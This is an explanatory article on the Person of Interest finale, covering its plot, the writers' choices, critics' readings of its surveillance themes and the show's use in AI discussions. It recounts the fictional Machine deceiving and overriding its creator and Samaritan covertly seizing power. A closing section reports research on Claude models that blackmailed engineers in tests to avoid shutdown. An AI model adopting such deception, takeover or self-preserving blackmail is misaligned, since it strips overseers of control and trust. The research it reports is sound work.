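While they wait on the roof, the Machine tells Finch that it had to understand people to predict them. It broke their lives into moments and found that a person's last moment often revealed the most about them. In The Workprint's account of the scene, the Machine says that 56 million people die every year and "I was there with all of them". Finch never gave it the capacity for despair, so it had to create its own. Eventually it came to see human life as precious because it is short.

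The Machine had also once overheard something that helped, but the virus has damaged its memory. It can recall only that everyone dies alone, "and then something else". Finch is amused that it learned the secret of life and forgot it.

The Machine remembers the rest during Reese's last stand. A businessman had collapsed and died in the street, and the police found a birthday card for his son in his briefcase. After breaking the news to the family, one of the officers told his partner at a bar that everyone dies alone, but if you help or love someone and even one person remembers you, "maybe you never really die at all". The episode also shows Finch's father, who died of dementia in a care facility without a visit from his son, and the funeral of Reese's father, who died saving four people.

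AfterEllen's *“Person of Interest” recap (5.13)* argues that nobody in these scenes dies alone, because the Machine is with them. But being watched through a camera is little comfort to people who don't know the Machine is there. Reese, at least, can hear it. The officer's idea about being remembered is more convincing, and it probably appealed to the Machine because it had hired people to type its memories back in every day.

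### The phone rings

A week later, the authorities have contained the virus. Senator Garrison blames the cyberattack on China and says the government's surveillance program is finished. Shaw finds Blackwell packing to leave. He says her friends wouldn't want her to kill him. She agrees, points out that they're all dead, and shoots him. She then collects Bear, the team's dog, from Fusco, who is recovering. Neither she nor Fusco knows what happened to Finch or Reese. Finch has gone to Italy, where he lets Grace see that he's alive.

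The computers in the wrecked subway station come back on. The Machine's copy has returned from the satellite, and a recorder plays a message that the dying Machine left for it. Viewers had heard part of this message at the start of the season without knowing who it was for. Shaw is walking Bear when a payphone rings. She answers, looks up at a surveillance camera and smiles.

The title comes from programming. In languages such as C, a program can finish by returning a number to the operating system, and by convention zero means that it ended without an error. The original Machine ends in this episode, having done what Finch built it to do, so the title would have given programmers a hint of the outcome.

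### Why the writers chose this ending

Nolan told TV Insider that he and Plageman had expected from the beginning that Reese would die, though he told TVLine that they hadn't wanted to be locked into it. Plageman thought Reese's death was clear from the pilot. He recalled Finch warning Reese that they would probably both get killed, in remarks to Deadline quoted by TV Series Finale. IBTimes UK's *Person of Interest season 5 finale* quotes him explaining that they spared Finch because he still had Grace, while Reese had nobody else.

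Nolan also wanted the finale to mirror the pilot, in which Finch saves Reese. The writers had planned to introduce Reese on the Manhattan Bridge, about to jump, but New York State wouldn't let them film there. The simulation of his suicide in ".exe" also shows that Finch saved him.

Nolan and Plageman never considered killing everyone, which Nolan thought would have been untrue to the show. They had always meant somebody to pick up the phone at the end, and Plageman chose Shaw because she was so much like Reese. Nolan's one regret about the last scene was that viewers can't tell Shaw is hearing Root's voice. He and Plageman had written dialogue for the call but cut it because it got in the way of the music.

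### The Machine's conduct

The Machine wins by doing several things that Finch had tried to prevent. It tricks him with a statement that is technically true. Finch had decided to go, knowing he would die, but the Machine takes that choice away from him, though a day or so earlier it had let him decide whether to release a virus worldwide. It also favours him over Reese, despite his old lesson that nobody is worth more than anyone else.

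Still, Finch had just tricked Reese and locked him up for the same purpose. One of them had to die and both had volunteered, so valuing their lives equally couldn't settle who should go. Reese was much more likely to succeed. Finch could barely stand, and if he had gone to the right roof, Samaritan's agents would probably have killed him before the upload finished. The Machine could have told Finch all this when it called the vault. Presumably it thought he wouldn't listen, and it was probably right.

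The snipers are a bigger change. The Machine used to let people decide whether anyone should die, but now it hires people to kill, as Samaritan does. It has a very good reason, since it is stopping an execution already under way.

Finch's ICE-9 virus brings down the global banking system, and the news reports riots. The crash is worse than the one the team once broke into the stock exchange to prevent. Finch had refused to have Congressman McCourt killed, but he releases the virus even though it puts an unknown number of strangers at risk.

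Nolan defended using the virus by arguing that the world could recover from the damage. It might never have recovered from Samaritan, which was already killing people in secret and would only have become harder to remove. That's a strong argument, although the series makes it easier to accept by showing little of the harm. The A.V. Club noted that the streets around the team look calm for a global collapse, and most of the networks are working again a week later.

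The last problem is that the Machine restarts without Finch there to teach it, and the government thinks the whole program is over, so nobody can stop it. When the Machine last came back from a fragment, it sent an assassin after Reese, and Finch had to persuade it to change its mind. Nolan told TV Insider that the restarted Machine "is still Root", and compared it to an amnesiac who finds notes explaining who they used to be. The Person of Interest Wiki counts it as the 44th version.

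This time the new Machine has its predecessor's message to guide it, and it still contacts a human by payphone. Shaw could refuse to help, and so could the second team that "Synecdoche" introduced in Washington. But Shaw has just killed a man who was packing a suitcase, which makes her an odd choice to act as the new Machine's conscience.

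## How the series is used in discussions of AI

"return 0" drew 6.51 million viewers the night it aired and 9.01 million within a week. The first figure was well below the previous season's finale, but the viewers who had stayed mostly liked the ending. *Person of Interest series finale delivers closure* (2016), a student's review in The Rocky Mountain Collegian, credited the writers with "a perfect job of wrapping things up". Gizmodo's *How Person of Interest Became Essential Science Fiction Television* described such a clear victory as unexpected for a team that was so often the underdog.

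AfterEllen's recapper thought the finale resolved a long-running conflict between two of the show's refrains by making Ingram's "Everyone is relevant to someone" the show's credo. The other refrain was Reese's warning to Jessica, before he met Finch, that everyone dies alone and no one is coming to save you.

Nolan has since made *Westworld* and other work that critics took more seriously, but he says people talk to him about *Person of Interest* "more than almost anything I've done". Many want to discuss how much of it came true.

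### Nolan's forecast

In 2014, Nolan told Kate Aurthur of BuzzFeed that he was "pretty confident" artificial general intelligence (AGI) would emerge within ten years. AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of human thinking. People who worried about AI risk shared the remark online, mostly as a sign that somebody on network television took the idea seriously. In Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan's 'Person of Interest' predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025), the interviewer recalled that the forecast had sounded bizarre to laymen at the time but said it "now seems about right".

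That's slightly generous. The ten years Nolan predicted ended in 2024, when chatbots could write essays and code but couldn't safely be left to do long tasks alone. By late 2026, AI agents do a good deal of skilled work on their own. Whether that counts as AGI depends on the definition, but Nolan was wrong by a few years at most, in a field where experts have been wrong by decades.

Nolan told Semafor that he had consulted Elon Musk and two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and he credited them and his writers with the technical details. The forecast is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because Nolan was partly repeating what people close to the technology already expected. He doesn't claim unusual foresight himself, saying that "the pieces of it were right there if you cared to look at them."

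The show's other famous prediction, mass government surveillance, also had precedents. The show had been running for almost two years when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed how much data the agency was collecting. Grondin (2014) wrote in *Publicizing the US National Security State through Entertainment* that the Machine almost anticipated PRISM, one of the programs Snowden exposed. But the government had already tried something similar in public. The Pentagon set up the Information Awareness Office in 2002 to track potential terrorists, and Congress stopped funding it a year later. Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez (2016) wrote in *The Discourse of Fear in American TV Fiction* that Nolan drew directly on the office's documents. Watts added that William Binney, an NSA insider, had raised objections almost a decade before the show began, though hardly anyone noticed.

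Some of the series' smaller details seem more plausible now than when it aired. Semafor pointed to the gunfight over games consoles, which the team needs for their processors, and to Samaritan's theft of generators for electricity. Real AI companies are short of chips and power. Even the briefcase is less far-fetched than it seemed in 2015, since the numbers that make up a large trained model fit on a few ordinary drives.

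The series was less accurate about who would build AI, since both systems begin as government projects. Nolan knew that this was already out of date, and said in the BuzzFeed interview that the real race was among private companies. Greer's bargain with Senator Garrison, which leaves a company in control of the system, has proved more accurate.

The Machine's accuracy is still fantasy. Gizmodo's *What makes the Machine on Person of Interest a science fiction rarity* quotes Nolan joking at Comic-Con in 2013, a few weeks after Snowden's leaks, that the science-fictional part of the show was "that our Machine works". He hoped the NSA had collected so much data that it couldn't find anything useful in it. AI has since become far better at understanding speech and text, but no system can reliably name the people who will be involved in a murder tomorrow.

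Unlike in the series, AI did not arrive in secret. AI companies advertise their products, and people argue about them constantly. In 2015, io9 praised the series for showing an AI takeover that most people don't know is happening, and called this more realistic than the robot uprising in the *Terminator* films. People might still not notice an AI influencing them in the way Samaritan does when it rigs an election. This seems closer to what worries Nolan now. In a 2024 interview that Semafor quotes, he expected AI's manipulation of social media and public sentiment to be "a disaster", and said he was afraid of people misusing AI or being misled by it.

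### A good AI and a bad one

Nolan had been trying to write a benevolent AI since before the series began. When he started on the film *Interstellar* in 2006, he thought ship's computers that betray the crew had become a cliché, so he gave the crew loyal robots. At Comic-Con he said that in books "you don't really see benevolent AI", and that nobody could deny the Machine was benevolent, because it was saving people.

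Gizmodo's writer agreed that this was rare. The only other example the writer could think of was the Minds, the AIs that run the Culture in Iain M. Banks's novels, and they are friendly but a little indifferent to humans. The writer excluded Isaac Asimov's robots because the Three Laws constrain them without making them kind.

By that standard the Machine is a doubtful case too, given how tightly Finch had constrained it. Nolan's better evidence was that the Machine, whose main job was to stop terrorists, "found a way to save irrelevant lives", as if it wanted Ingram to start pulling out the names. The government had never asked for this. But Nolan was speaking before the third season, when the Machine sent the team after Congressman McCourt, and before viewers learned about the 42 versions that Finch had thrown away. A viewer who has seen those episodes can still call the Machine benevolent,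 but would have to add that Finch's other attempts weren't.

Watts admired the Machine for nearly the opposite reason. He gave up on the series after a month and returned only because people he respected, including some scientists, kept telling him it had become good. He thought most of the first two seasons were dreadful and never came to like the weekly victims, but he called the series perhaps "the most consistently well-thought-out and rewarding exploration of artificial intelligence" he had seen.

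A scene at the start of the second season won Watts over. Finch is missing, and Reese looks into a street camera and demands the Machine's help. A payphone rings, and the Machine answers in single words, each in a different person's recorded voice, like a ransom note made from newspaper clippings. Reese has to work out the code. Watts had been dreading the Machine's voice, because television computers always have one. He was delighted to find an AI that was possibly awake but "not remotely like us". He contrasted it with the stock plot in which a computer wakes up, becomes more human and starts wondering about compassion and love.

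Watts wrote that in April 2015, more than a year before the finale. The finale is much closer to the plot he was making fun of, as the Machine talks in Root's voice about despair, love and how a person can live on in somebody's memory. The show's writers had prepared for this, though. Watts picked out Root's argument from the first season that nothing can predict human behavior unless it in some way understands human behavior, and the Machine tells Finch much the same thing on the roof. This is a good argument for a Machine that understands grief, but it doesn't explain why the Machine should grieve, and the finale moves from one to the other with little explanation.

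Gizmodo's essay on the finale treats the weekly cases, which Watts put up with, as essential. Both AIs see and hear everything, so viewers need another way to tell them apart. Two seasons of rescues had shown that the Machine used what it knew about people to save them and waited until somebody was in danger, whereas Samaritan acts against people who haven't threatened anyone. The essay also points out that the Machine comforts the man who made Samaritan, while Samaritan tries to kill the man who made the Machine. Gizmodo's essay has the stronger argument, because without the rescues viewers would have only Finch's word that his surveillance system was the good one.

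People have also used Samaritan to explain real warnings about AI. In January 2015, scientists including Stephen Hawking signed an open letter urging care in developing it. Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Shows Us Why Stephen Hawking Is Worried About AI* used Samaritan, which was then beginning its takeover of the US government, to illustrate why they might be right. Samaritan is an awkward example, however, because Greer wants an AI to rule and gets one. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that turn out differently from what their developers wanted.

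By the show's fifteenth anniversary, writers could assume readers knew more of the vocabulary. The Spanish blogger Wicho (2026), in *Person of Interest (Vigilados), una gran serie sobre la vigilancia sin límites*, watched the whole series on Netflix that summer and found it far more relevant than when it started. He connected it with ChatGPT and with armies that use AI to choose targets. He also listed alignment as one of its subjects, describing it as whether an AI fits the needs of its users.

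That definition leaves out the people the Machine watches. Finch saw the wishes of its government users as part of the danger.

### Fear and surveillance

Academic critics have mostly been interested in the show's surveillance, and some think the series is bad for its viewers. Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez studied the first four seasons using the ideas of the sociologist Frank Furedi. Furedi argues that after the 11 September 2001 attacks, Western societies stopped asking how probable a disaster was and began treating any possible disaster as inevitable. In his view, people who think this way feel helpless and want someone to protect them, whatever the consequences.

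They argue that *Person of Interest* encourages this through suspicion, since anybody whose number comes up might be dangerous, and through helplessness. Ordinary people in the series are frightened and grateful, and only a few heroes with money, secret information and unusual fighting skill can do much.

Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez find some "timid hints" of criticism, such as the corrupt police and the government's illegal prisons, but they think the plot undermines most of it. The heroes never consider political action. The one group that organizes against surveillance, Vigilance, is violent, and Greer turns out to have created it.

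Their figures weaken the point about suspicion. They count 16 victims and 7 aggressors among the first season's numbers, and 20 victims and one perpetrator in the third, and offer this as proof of how vulnerable everybody is. But anyone who watched the third season every week would have learned that a stranger with something to hide is almost always the one who needs help.

Other writers have taken the same plots as a warning. *Man vs. Machine vs. Machine*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, found "countless examples of the folly of letting government sacrifice liberty for security". The Vigilance story supports that reading at least as well as the other one, since a surveillance company invents a terrorist threat to get the government's data. Grondin acknowledged that national security dramas can advertise the security state or criticize it, and he treated *Person of Interest*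 as a basis for criticism. In *Tales from the cyborg society*, Trapero-Llobera (2020) compared the series with three other stories about AI, including *Psycho-Pass*, a Japanese animated series in which a computer rates every citizen's likelihood of committing a crime. She argued that thinking about constant surveillance makes audiences more aware and more able to act, nearly the opposite of what Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez had concluded.

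These critics mostly infer the show's effect on viewers from its plot. A survey of viewers would be more useful than another interpretation of Vigilance.

The series best answers the charge of helplessness in its fifth season, which Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez didn't cover. The second team in Washington consists of three people who needed rescuing when their numbers came up in earlier seasons and who now rescue others. This is only a partial answer, because one of the three is a technology billionaire, another is a former soldier, and they work in secret for the Machine, as Finch's team does. The critics are right that the public never finds out, even after the war, that two AIs were fighting over its future. Finch objects to Samaritan because it takes decisions away from humanity, but hardly anyone outside his circle gets to make those decisions.

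### The Machine's voice

*Terror TV and Person of Interest*, a short note on the media-studies site MediaCommons, is the sharpest criticism of the ending. Its author had thought the show took a dark view of surveillance, but the last season changed that opinion. The note argues that the season begins well, with glitches in the familiar opening titles, Greer's voice cutting in to remind viewers that they asked for this, and Samaritan relabeling the heroes as threats. It argues that later episodes try to make automated surveillance seem kind again by giving the Machine a woman's voice and then making its routines sentimental, until it is delivering lessons on the nobility of sacrifice.

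The author borrows an idea from the scholar Rebecca Adelman about the tearful female agents in dramas such as *Homeland*. Their tears let viewers feel sad amid the killing and spying without feeling bad about either, so nobody has to stop. The finale could easily have a similar effect. Viewers have just lost Root, and a system that watches the entire population now speaks to them in her voice, so it would be hard for them to want it switched off.

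Root, however, is an odd model for a soothing female assistant, because she was a contract killer who kidnapped Finch. She had also spent years arguing that the Machine deserved a voice. The Machine's own reason, according to a conference abstract from MAPACA, a regional popular culture association, is that it knows best the people it watches most and can reproduce Root with 99.6 per cent accuracy. On that reading, the voice is a way for Root to go on existing.

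This explains why the Machine would choose Root's voice, but the MediaCommons complaint is about how the choice affects the audience. The finale gives the critic much to cite, since it presents the Machine's constant watching as company for the dying.

### AI researchers and AI models

Arguments about AI values have made very little direct use of *Person of Interest*, although people often call the series prophetic. The clearest connection is Omohundro (2014), in *Person of Interest DVD*. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, recorded a discussion with Nolan and Plageman about the future of AI for the third season's DVD. He wrote that the show "beautifully explores" ethical questions about privacy, security and AI, and that its later seasons deal with what happens when intelligent systems develop agency and come into conflict. He recommends the show but doesn't use its plot to argue for a particular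 way of giving an AI good values. Online discussions of AI risk have mostly treated the show as news or entertainment.

*Westworld* may have had more influence on engineers than *Person of Interest*. Nolan told Semafor that people working on AI memory had said they were basing some of their ideas on that show's "reveries", small mannerisms that lead its robots back to memories their owners meant to erase. He wasn't sure whether to be alarmed or flattered. He didn't mention anyone drawing on the way the Machine, a few years earlier, got around its own memory erasures with the help of hired typists.

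Stories can also reach AI models directly, as training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. They think a model took such a scenario for the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI that it had most likely learned from science fiction. To change those expectations, they generated new stories about AIs that behave well and trained a model on 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) of them. Its misconduct fell significantly, although the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger collection, which added documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that older fiction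 caused the problem. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) include *Person of Interest* among 824 works from which they had a language model recall decisions by AIs and robots, which they turned into test questions. The fictional machines' decisions agreed with human judgment only 21.2 per cent of the time, against 95.8 per cent for current models with a set of written rules. But the questions depend on a language model's memory of the plots, which is sometimes wrong, and the study tested how models answer them, so its results don't show what a model has learned from the series.
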